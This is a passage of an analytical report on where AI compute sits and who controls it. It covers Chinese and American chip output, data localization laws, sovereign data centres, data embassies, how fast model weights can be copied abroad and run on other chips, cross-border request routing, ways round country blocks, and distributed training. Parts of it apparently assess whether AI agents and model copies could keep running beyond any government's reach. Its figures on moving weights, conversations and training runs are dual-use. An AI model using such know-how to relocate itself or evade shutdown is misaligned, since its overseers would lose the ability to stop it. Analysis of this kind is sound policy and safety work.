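The gap can widen despite growth in China, because Nvidia is growing faster from a larger base. Sources disagree more about the period after 2030. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could then overtake the United States, because it might have mastered advanced lithography while American data centres ran short of power. Epoch AI also expects China's own lithography machines to arrive only after 2030. In its optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

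American policy could change this sooner. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, although regulators had still not cleared the orders when ChinaTalk made its estimate. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in a single year until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double the computing power now in the country, and could free enough chips for Chinese companies to build large data centres abroad.

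## What do data localization laws and sovereign computing programmes change?

Most governments have no AI chip industry or large cloud company of their own, and they have two main ways to bring more computing under their authority. The first is data localization laws, which make companies keep certain data in the country or restrict sending it abroad. These mainly affect where data and agents' files are stored. The second is sovereign computing programmes, which help pay for data centres at home. These change where some chips are located, but almost all of those chips are still American.

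### Four kinds of localization law

Many countries now have laws to control the data that crosses their borders, as they control goods and people, though these laws differ a lot in strictness. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces the idea that states should have this control to the term "Internet sovereignty" in a Chinese government white paper of 2010. In the 1990s the American writer John Perry Barlow had told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather", meaning on the internet. Chander and Sun (2023), in *Sovereignty 2.0*, quote him as an example of a failed prediction.

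| Kind | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | India's rules on company accounts | A company can keep its electronic books on a foreign server, but must back them up daily on a server in India |
| Local processing | Russia's personal data law, as amended in 2025 | A company that collects Russian citizens' data must first record and store it in databases in Russia |
| Conditions on transfer | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data can go to countries that the EU has approved, or elsewhere under safeguards such as standard contracts |
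| Conditions on transfer | China's Personal Information Protection Law | Operators of critical infrastructure and companies with data on very many people must store it in China and pass a security assessment before exporting it |
| Ban on export | The United Arab Emirates' 2019 law on health data | Health data must stay in the country, with exceptions such as some telemedicine and research |

One country can have several kinds of data localization rule. India's central bank requires payment companies to store their data only in India. They can process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy within a day. China's rules depend on how many people the data covers. Since March 2024, most companies have needed no special procedure to export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. Exports covering more than a million people require a security assessment.

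Storing data in the right country may not be enough to comply. In 2025 the Irish data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. The regulator treated this access as a transfer to China, although the servers were elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a European company that sends customer records to a model in another country is transferring them, even if the model's operator keeps no copy.

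Data localization laws apply to companies that hold personal data or records from a particular sector, such as health or banking. They rarely mention model weights, but they might cover a model that has memorised personal data from its training material. In December 2024 the EU's data protection board said that regulators must judge case by case whether such a model is anonymous. If it isn't, the GDPR could apply to its weights. For most models, though, a government that wants to keep the weights in the country would need an export control.

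Data localization laws may even cause model weights to spread. Suppose a hospital in Dubai uses an agent that reads patient records, and the law bars the hospital from sending those records to a model in Virginia. The hospital then needs a model that runs in the Emirates. It can download an open-weight model, or an American developer can put a copy of its closed model in a local cloud region. Either way, the agent's files stay in the country and another copy of a model is brought there to process them.

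A government can enforce a data localization law only against companies that have something to lose in its country. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for storing Russians' data abroad. LinkedIn lost its Russian users but didn't move the data to Russia. India had more success with payment companies. In 2021 its central bank stopped Mastercard from signing up new customers, and lifted the ban about a year later, after the company had complied.

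Keeping data in a country also does little to protect it from a foreign government that has authority over the cloud company. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act therefore has four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. Tech Policy Press describes the aim as effectively keeping non-EU providers out of sensitive work. Many governments elsewhere now also insist on full operational control of the cloud services they use, and some on majority local ownership, according to *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

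### What governments are building

The programmes below differ most in who operates the computers.

| Programme | Owner | Operator | Chips | Conditions from the supplier's government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Mostly private consortia | A company based in the EU | Mostly American at first | None specific to the programme in the tender |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private companies, such as Yotta | The same companies | Mostly Nvidia | Ordinary export rules |
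| Stargate UAE | G42, an Emirati company | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia | Security, reporting, investment in the United States |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Humain and foreign partners | Nvidia, AMD and other American makers | Security and reporting |
| Gefion, Denmark | A foundation and a state fund | A Danish company | Nvidia | Ordinary export rules |

**The European Union** plans up to seven "AI gigafactories" at a total cost of about €30 billion, with €10 billion from public budgets and the rest from private investors (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). Very little of this funding is certain, since the EU has committed only €1 billion and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Participating governments must at least match both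 sums. The EU is paying for computing time instead of construction, so the consortia have to finance the sites themselves, with the promise of a public customer once they open.

Stan describes sites of at least 100,000 advanced chips each, but the first phase is much smaller. In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, requests four medium sites with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents each and three large ones with at least 40,000 each. Together they would have at least 220,000, a fifth of what Colossus 2 in Tennessee has now. If the medium sites then expanded to their full size of 75,000 and the large ones to 100,000, the total would be 600,000, a little over half of what Colossus 2 has now.

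The programme is also late. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun a year later. No bids had arrived by 22 October 2026, three weeks before the original deadline, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), and the EU moved the deadline to 3 December. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids by then may not indicate a lack of interest. In November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, because some governments had not yet finished their budget procedures. At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, has announced a bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

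The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking expected to choose the winners of its AI gigafactories call in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, which means the second half of 2028 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be close to 200 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, and the gigafactories' first-phase minimum would be about 0.1% of that.

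Each site must have a coordinator that is incorporated in the EU and under the effective control of EU governments, companies or citizens. Qualified staff must carry out critical operations inside the Union, and the site's own data, including its logs, must stay there. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the law also excludes "high-risk vendors" from the supply chain. EU officials have used that term for Huawei.

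The tender makes a large exception for "anchor customers", who may be American hyperscalers. They can run their share of a site under their own arrangements, outside the general sovereignty conditions. An American order to such a company could therefore affect AI systems in a European gigafactory. But the site must screen all end users, including the hyperscalers' end users, and a public body must approve access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns. European governments could thus find out who was using the computers, which few governments can do at commercial sites.

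The EU's AI gigafactories will mostly use American chips for now. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. Under the tender, sites are expected to have a European software stack within four years of opening, but bidders are only encouraged to consider European chips in the second phase.

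**India** subsidises private computing. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Private companies buy and run the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users, including start-ups and researchers. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 accelerators. Even if each matched an H100, together they would have about a thirtieth of Colossus 2's computing power. One Indian company, Yotta, supplies over half of the mission's computing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. In February 2026 Bhashini, the government's translation service, moved from foreign hyperscalers to Yotta's cloud.

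The Gulf projects are the largest of these programmes, and the American government has imposed the most conditions on them. G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, is building Stargate UAE as part of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. When the two governments announced the campus in May 2025, the US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. G42 had already ended its partnership with Huawei under American pressure.

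Most of the chips then had to wait for licences. Aroko's newsletter *The Sovereign AI Fallacy* says the Gulf programmes were effectively frozen until November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips with security requirements. "Frozen" is a little strong, since construction was already under way in Abu Dhabi, but the site couldn't run AI without chips. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the approval covered nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have about 250,000 in December 2026, a level the site can't reach without further approvals.

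Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up its AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Humain has agreements with Nvidia and AMD, and in November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. The Commerce Department's November approval covered Humain as well as G42. Humain plans to have nearly 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, much more than it has been able to fill with chips so far.

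**Denmark** is an example of a small country moving more quickly. Its Gefion supercomputer, which has 1,528 H100s, opened in October 2024. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, paid most of the roughly $100 million cost, and a state investment fund paid the rest. A Danish company operates the machine in a building owned by Digital Realty, an American data centre company. Gefion's 191 servers could hold about 95 copies of a trillion-weight model.

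### How many countries pass each test of sovereignty?

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu used the 2025 Oxford census to assess countries at three levels of sovereignty: computing on their territory, domestic providers and domestic chip makers.

| Level | Result | Who passes |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 132 regions with accelerators | 33 countries, 24 of them with chips suited to training |
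| Provider | 87 regions American, 39 Chinese, 6 European | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Chip maker | Over 95% American | The United States and China |

So the number of countries that pass falls from 33 to a handful and then to two. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* presents the 95% as a share of the world's accelerators, but the census didn't count chips, so the figure is more likely a share of regions.

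The census also leaves out most of the programmes in this section. Its nine companies include neither Yotta nor G42, and Gefion isn't part of a large public cloud. ITPro quotes the researchers' warning that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. India, for example, fails the second test in the census although an Indian company has 16,000 H100s. Adding local providers would be less likely to change the results for chip makers, since these providers also buy mostly from Nvidia.

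Hawkins argues in the podcast *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy* (Ranjan and Hawkins, 2025) that it is misleading to ask whether a country is or isn't sovereign. A government that fears a sudden loss of service may care most about who the provider is, while one that wants to inspect a model before its release may only need the data centre to be on its territory. CSET finds that states can seek independence in some parts of the AI supply chain and accept foreign suppliers in others, especially if they care more about adopting AI quickly.

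### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country lets another state's law govern the data. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg under a treaty signed in 2017. The Estonian government keeps copies of important databases there, such as the population and land registers, so that it can keep working after an invasion or a large cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter the Estonian part of the building, much as they would at an ordinary embassy. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

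These data embassies store government records and weren't designed to run large AI models. Gulf states have extended the idea to commercial computing. A 2018 Bahraini decree lets foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres remain under the law of their own countries. Those countries' courts can issue orders about the data, and Bahraini authorities help enforce them.

Saudi Arabia published a more ambitious draft, the Global AI Hub Law, for consultation in April 2025. It has three types of hub:

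- In a private hub, a foreign government uses the data centre exclusively, under its own law and with diplomatic-style protections.
- In an extended hub, a company operates the site under an agreement with the foreign government, whose law applies.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider serves customers under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved. Saudi courts help to carry out the foreign courts' orders.

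India's finance minister also promised data embassies in the 2023 budget, for a special financial zone in Gujarat.

A law of this kind could solve a legal problem for a European or Asian government that wants to use cheap Gulf electricity without giving the host access to its data. But the host country would still control the power supply and the roads to the site, and could withdraw from the agreement, although doing so would damage its reputation with other customers. The chips would still need American licences. A German agency that ran a model in a private hub in Saudi Arabia, for example, would operate under German law but depend on the Saudi government for electricity and on the US government for permission to buy replacement chips.

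The drafts put the data in each type of hub under the law of a particular state. A private or extended hub also requires an agreement between governments, which an AI system without a government's backing couldn't obtain.

### More governments, or more customers?

Supporters of sovereign computing argue that it spreads AI among more countries. A Computer Weekly article, whose author runs an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi, bases this argument on inference, which can run at modest sites near a country's own users and may account for more than half of AI computing by 2030. The article mentions a 500-megawatt project in Brazil and 12,000 Nvidia chips that the company Cassava is installing in five African countries. Nvidia had estimated that all of Africa previously had about 80 of its chips.

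Deloitte predicts that companies outside the United States and China will double their share of AI computing from 10% to about 20% by 2030. The world total is growing so fast that these companies would have to grow considerably faster than Google and Amazon to do this. So far, the share has instead shifted towards the largest American owners.

Critics think the programmes mostly create new customers for American companies. In Richardson and colleagues' survey of data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 56% of AI projects by value and domestic companies only 19%. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for another 25%, and their data predate the Gulf agreements and the EU tender, but the gap is still large. Twenty-six countries had American operators but no Chinese ones, and eight had the reverse.

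American companies now sell AI sovereignty products to foreign governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined those sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. The products give buyers more control over data and over how models run locally, but the study, as quoted by CIO Dive, concludes that buyers "will remain structurally dependent" on the sellers. The European Commission's own sovereignty contracts include Google's technology, even though most of the winning providers were rated immune to supply disruption from outside the EU, according to ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement*.

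Independent European providers also struggle to find enough demand. AI chips lose value quickly, so they must run almost constantly to pay for themselves. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung finds that customers in fields like defence and health don't provide enough work, so many of the largest alternative providers rent spare capacity to the hyperscalers they were supposed to replace. The gigafactories could end up in the same position if hyperscalers become their main customers.

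Both sides are right, but about different forms of control. The programmes give more governments a building they can inspect or shut down. They hardly change who controls the chip supply, because nearly every project buys American chips. Who operates the data centre matters most in practice, because an operator can stop a system that is already running. Washington could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop work at Stargate UAE. It has no comparable authority over Yotta, and refusing to sell it new chips wouldn't switch off the ones it already has.

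A government with a domestic operator and an open-weight model could keep AI systems running against American wishes for perhaps four years, until its chips failed or became too outdated. The Indian operator Yotta's 16,000 H100 chips could hold about 1,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. This is small compared with the American sites, but enough to run a national translation service or a large number of agents. Only the Indian government could easily stop them.

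## How readily can a model be copied to another country and run there?

A large model's weights can reach another country in minutes or hours. Running the model there also requires enough available accelerators and software that works on them. A company like Yotta in India can do this with an open-weight model, but not with a closed one.

### How long the file takes to send

The size of the file depends on how many weights, or parameters, the model has and how precisely the file stores each one. Developers often train a model at 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which is 4,000 gigabits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link, common in data centres, can transfer them in just under seven minutes. A 1-gigabit link, which many households can buy, takes 67 minutes.

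Real files are somewhat larger, partly because they store some of the weights more precisely. The table covers two open-weight models from autumn 2026, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral and Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The Mistral sizes come from *Mistral Large 4*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of models. The Kimi sizes come from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, by the Chinese technology writer 问舟 (2026).

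| Model and precision | Size (gigabytes) | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion parameters), "1-bit" | 233 | 31 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, 4-bit | 605 | 81 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, 8-bit | 1,115 | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters), 4-bit | About 1,400 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
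| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16-bit | About 5,600 | 12.4 hours | 75 minutes |

These times are for a link running at full speed throughout. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary home connection, the 4-bit Kimi file would take 31 hours. The file would also fit on a two-terabyte drive that a traveller could carry in a pocket.

Anyone trying to stop the download would have to act against more than one website. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the file on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the official description of the previous version, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site.

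Rounding the weights makes a model slightly worse. Unsloth measured how often each compressed version of Mistral Large 4 chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original. The 4-bit version matched the original 97.8% of the time and the smallest version 90.6%. Many of the differences are probably harmless, such as a choice between synonyms, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens has many chances to make a mistake. Moonshot avoided most of this loss in Kimi K3 by using 4-bit weights during the last stages of training, so the model learned to work with them.

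### What hardware holds the model

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for each token. Its weights are divided into many groups, called experts, and it uses only a few of these for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the server still has to keep all the experts in memory because the next token may need different ones.

The trillion-weight model in earlier sections used one byte per weight and needed 13 H100s in two servers. At 4 bits per weight, it can fit on one server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth recommends 630 gigabytes for the 4-bit version, including some working space.

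That leaves almost no room for users' conversations. A server stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation before each new token. DeepSeek's V3 model needs about 70 kilobytes of cache per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, takes up 7 gigabytes. The table shows how many such conversations a server could hold at once alongside the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, if that model needed as much cache per token as V3.

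| Server with eight | Total memory (gigabytes) | Left for users | Long conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 640 | 10 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 1,024 | 394 | 56 |
| Nvidia H200s | 1,128 | 498 | 71 |
| Nvidia B200s | 1,440 | 810 | 115 |
| Nvidia B300s | About 2,300 | About 1,670 | About 240 |

A company that wanted to serve customers would therefore not use the H100 server, although the model fits in its memory. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the requirement as an eight-chip server with more than a terabyte of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big for most of these servers even at 4 bits. It would need two servers with H200s or one with B300s. Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with B300s as suitable for the earlier K3, which is the same size.

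Many agents can share one copy of a model, because each needs only its own cache. An H200 server draws about as much power as an H100 server, so one megawatt can run roughly 100 H200 servers. These would hold 100 copies of the model and about 7,100 agents with long records, or more if the servers cleared the caches of idle agents. The number of AI instances at a site therefore depends heavily on whether one counts agents or copies of the model.

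A single user can manage with far less hardware and without a data centre. According to Unsloth, the smallest version of Mistral Large 4 should fit on an Apple Mac Studio desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory. This version would choose a different token from the original about one time in eleven, and the desktop would have little memory left for long conversations. A large population of agents would still need accelerators, because desktops like this are slow and each can serve only a few users.

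### Moving to another maker's chips

A model's weights are numbers, so the model can run on any maker's chips if suitable software exists. Each operation in a model, such as multiplying two arrays, needs a small program called a kernel, and engineers tune kernels to a particular chip to make them fast. Most AI researchers learned to do this with Nvidia's CUDA software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says this has created "enormous switching costs".

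Popular models have quickly become easier to move to other makers' chips. In early 2025, the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow had DeepSeek's R1 model running on Huawei's Ascend chips a couple of weeks after its release. Later that year, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp ran on chips from Huawei and another Chinese maker, Cambricon, on the day it was released. It came with kernels written in TileLang, a programming language meant for several makers' chips. First-day support requires the developer and the chip maker to cooperate in advance, so a model without that help could take longer to move.

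A model can lose little speed when it moves from Nvidia's chips to another maker's. Huawei and SiliconFlow reported in June 2025 that each Ascend 910C in Huawei's CloudMatrix system generated 1,943 tokens a second when running R1. DeepSeek's service had averaged about 1,850 for each Nvidia H800, the H100 variant for China. The comparison favors Huawei, because its figure comes from a test and DeepSeek's from a day of real traffic. Huawei's engineers had also designed much of the software around this one type of model. A customer who moves a model in a hurry, without as much engineering work, should expect lower speeds.

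Running a model on different chips can also make its answers worse. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and in August and September 2025 users complained that the model had got worse. The company traced part of the problem to Google's TPUs. A wrong setting had made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a fault in the software that prepares programs for the TPUs sometimes made it miss the most likely next token. Anthropic developed Claude and still took weeks to find these errors, so someone with less expertise might run a slightly broken copy for months without noticing.

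Amazon's release of Ergo, its first open-weight model, gives some evidence of how fast outsiders can adapt a model to other chips. Amazon (2026) advertised that customers could run it on their own hardware. But a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said that Amazon had optimised it for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easily others could use it at first. Two days later, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers selling access to it. Most of them probably use Nvidia's chips.

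Developers also have a commercial reason to make models portable, since more companies can then host them. For Kimi K3, Moonshot chose a 4-bit format that works on a wide range of hardware. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot tested it on Nvidia's H200 and on other makers' processors.

### Chips, conversations and distance

Spare AI chips are harder to find than the software. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot introduced its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the model's weights later that month, so other companies could run it on their own chips.

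Moving a large AI workload abroad would quickly use up the spare capacity there. For example, Nusajaya in Malaysia, the largest known site outside the United States, has less than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and other customers are presumably already using most of Nusajaya's capacity.

An operator can move a conversation in progress by sending only its text and having the model at the destination read it again, which usually takes seconds. The text of a 100,000-token conversation takes up less than half a megabyte, whereas its cache takes up 7 gigabytes and would take nearly a minute to send over a 1-gigabit link. Sending only the text may be the only option if the new site uses different chips or software, because the old cache might not work there.

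The text must be complete, though. Kimi K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Moonshot trained it to work from conversation records that include that reasoning. An agent copied with only its questions and answers would work less well. Developers of closed models often return the reasoning only as a summary or in encrypted form, so a customer who switches to another company's model may be unable to bring the full reasoning along.

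Distance slows agents only modestly. A signal to the far side of the world and back, 20,000 kilometres each way, takes at least 200 milliseconds. If an agent called its model 300 times during a task, the delay would add at least one minute. In Amazon's tests, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes per coding task, so an extra minute would make a task of that length about 7% longer.

The chips that hold a single copy of a model need to be close together. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and Kimi K3 has 93. Engineers usually speed this up by dividing the work within each layer among several chips, which must exchange results before the next layer can start. If those chips were at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, every exchange would take at least five milliseconds, so each token would take almost half a second and an answer of 1,000 tokens nearly eight minutes.

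Engineers could put the first half of the layers at one site and the second half at the other. Each token would then make only one round trip, which would add ten milliseconds per token, or ten seconds over a 1,000-token answer. A copy split across a border could therefore run at a tolerable speed, but either government could stop it.

### How providers already send requests abroad

Cloud companies routinely move requests between countries. They load the same model onto servers in many regions. When a customer sends a request, the company's software forwards it over the company's own network to one of those regions with free capacity. Servers there run the model and return the answer. The customer's stored files normally stay in the original region, and the customer may never find out where the model ran.

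Customers can limit this routing, usually to one of three areas:

- A **global** setting lets the provider use any region that has the model.
- A **zone** setting keeps requests within an area such as the United States or the European Union.
- A **regional** setting keeps them in one cloud region.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell versions of these options, though not for every model. In ModelIndex.ai's listing for Ergo, Amazon's own service is labelled "global" and one offer from the company InferenceNet is labelled "us". The narrower options give customers access to less capacity, and for some models they cost about 10% more. A European hospital might pay extra to keep its requests in the EU, while an agent with no legal constraints would normally use the global setting.

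Inference is less mobile than routing makes it look, because a request can switch from Ireland to Japan in a fraction of a second only if the provider has already put the weights and accelerators in both places. If a government closed the Irish region, the software could send requests to other regions, as it does during a technical failure, but the provider would have to find enough capacity there to handle them. An order to the provider itself could stop the model in every region at once.

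### Closed models and cut-offs by country

An agent's files can be anywhere, but a closed model runs only where its developer, or a cloud company with the developer's permission, has put it. Developers restrict access to the weights and guard them against theft. Someone who stole them could run that version much like an open-weight model.

A developer can refuse service by country. It can check a request's IP address, the customer's payment details and where the customer's company is registered. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy in March 2023, after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes that the authority accepted.

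OpenAI had never officially offered its models in China, but many Chinese developers used them anyway through its programming interface. In June 2024 the company warned these users that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. Chinese AI companies offered discounts and help with switching to their own models. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, said that its service for eligible Chinese customers would not change, so those customers could still use the models through Microsoft if OpenAI cut them off.

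Both blocks depended on knowing who the customer was. Users can get round such a block by hiding their address with a virtual private network, which passes traffic through a computer in another country, by buying access from a reseller, or by using fake accounts, as Anthropic suspected Alibaba of doing. None of these methods could get round Anthropic's shutdown of its newest models for all customers in June 2026. Stopping a closed model completely requires only the cooperation of its developer and hosts.

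A customer who is cut off from a model can connect the agent's files to another one, perhaps from a different country. When some closed models are unavailable, the obvious replacement is an open-weight model, and the customer has to consider how much worse it would be.

### How far behind are the models that anyone can run?

By one measure, the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap to the leading developers may be wider, since they may have better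 unreleased models.

Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, even unintentionally, because the questions may be in its training material, which would make private tests the better guide.

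Amazon's comparison shows a similar contrast. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, slightly more than the 75.2% of Claude Fable 5.2, the model that led Raschka's ranking. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, the order was quite different:

| Model | Weights | Score on very long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 60.1% |
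| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 44.9% |
| Ergo | Open | 20.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 13.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 7.3% |

Amazon designed the test and may have improved Ergo with similar tasks in mind, but it had no obvious reason to favour its competitors' closed models. Very long tasks are also the ones that matter most for agents that work without supervision. Closed models have improved so fast at these that a model a few months behind can fail most of the tasks that the leaders complete. Evidence from ordinary use is less discouraging for open-weight models. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came 13th overall, and first among open-weight models, in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real agent sessions.

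For many purposes, an agent that lost access to its closed model could continue with an open-weight one, though it would be somewhat less capable. Its operator would also gain some security, because no developer could later withdraw the model. Moonshot (China), Amazon (United States) and Mistral (France) have all published weights that others can host, so an operator who distrusts one of these governments can choose a model from another country.

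Someone who has downloaded a model can't count on getting the next one, though, because the developer can keep its later models closed. A copy that nobody improves falls further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights and 93 days behind a month later. Someone with no better model would be a year behind by September 2027.

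## Can training be moved, or spread over several countries?

Someone who can't get newer models could try to train one, from scratch or from an open-weight model. Training is tied to one place more than inference is, because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. A developer can still move a training run by stopping it, saving its state and resuming on another cluster. The saved state is about three times the size of the weights, because the software also keeps two running averages for each weight. For a trillion-weight model at four bytes per number, that is 12 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can send in under three hours. Getting the second cluster is much harder than sending the data, because it must be about as large as the first for the run to continue at the same speed.

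A developer without a large cluster might want to combine several small ones in different countries. How well that works depends mostly on the network between them.

### How much data one step moves

In the standard method, data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. At every step, each group processes different text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error. The groups average their gradients, and each group must wait for the average before it can make the same change to its copy and start the next step.

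Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the communication delay in training a model like DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights and about 235,000 training steps. At 32 bits per number, sending one gradient and receiving the average means transferring 43 trillion bits. The first row of the table is Epoch AI's result, and the others apply the same calculation to faster connections.

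| Connection | One exchange | All 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet, 60 megabits per second | 8 days | About 5,000 years |
| Link between data centres, 10 gigabits per second | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| Inside a cluster, 256 links of 400 gigabits per second | 0.4 seconds | 27 hours |

The cluster is fast partly because engineers split each copy of the model across many chips, and each chip exchanges only its part of the gradient over its own link. Delays inside a cluster are also only a few microseconds, compared with tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*.

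Training is also fragile because the chips work in lockstep, so one failed chip can stop all the others. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A run that depended on several countries' networks and power supplies would have more ways to fail.

### Working alone and merging later

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way for groups of chips to communicate much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described an algorithm that works as follows:

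1. Every group starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The groups average these differences.
5. An "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights. It also has momentum, which means that it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates.
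6. Every group copies the updated weights and returns to step 2.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one group changes it to 0.90 while another changes it to 0.96. The reductions are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.93. If earlier rounds had also lowered the weight, momentum would bring it slightly below 0.93.

With eight groups, this worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the DeepSeek example, it would reduce the exchanges from 235,000 to 470. These would take 23 days over the 10-gigabit link, but still more than ten years over the home connection.

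Later methods reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights in parts while the chips continue computing. SparseLoCo divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The message is 146 times smaller than the full block would be at 32 bits per number. Each group keeps what it didn't send and adds it to the next round.

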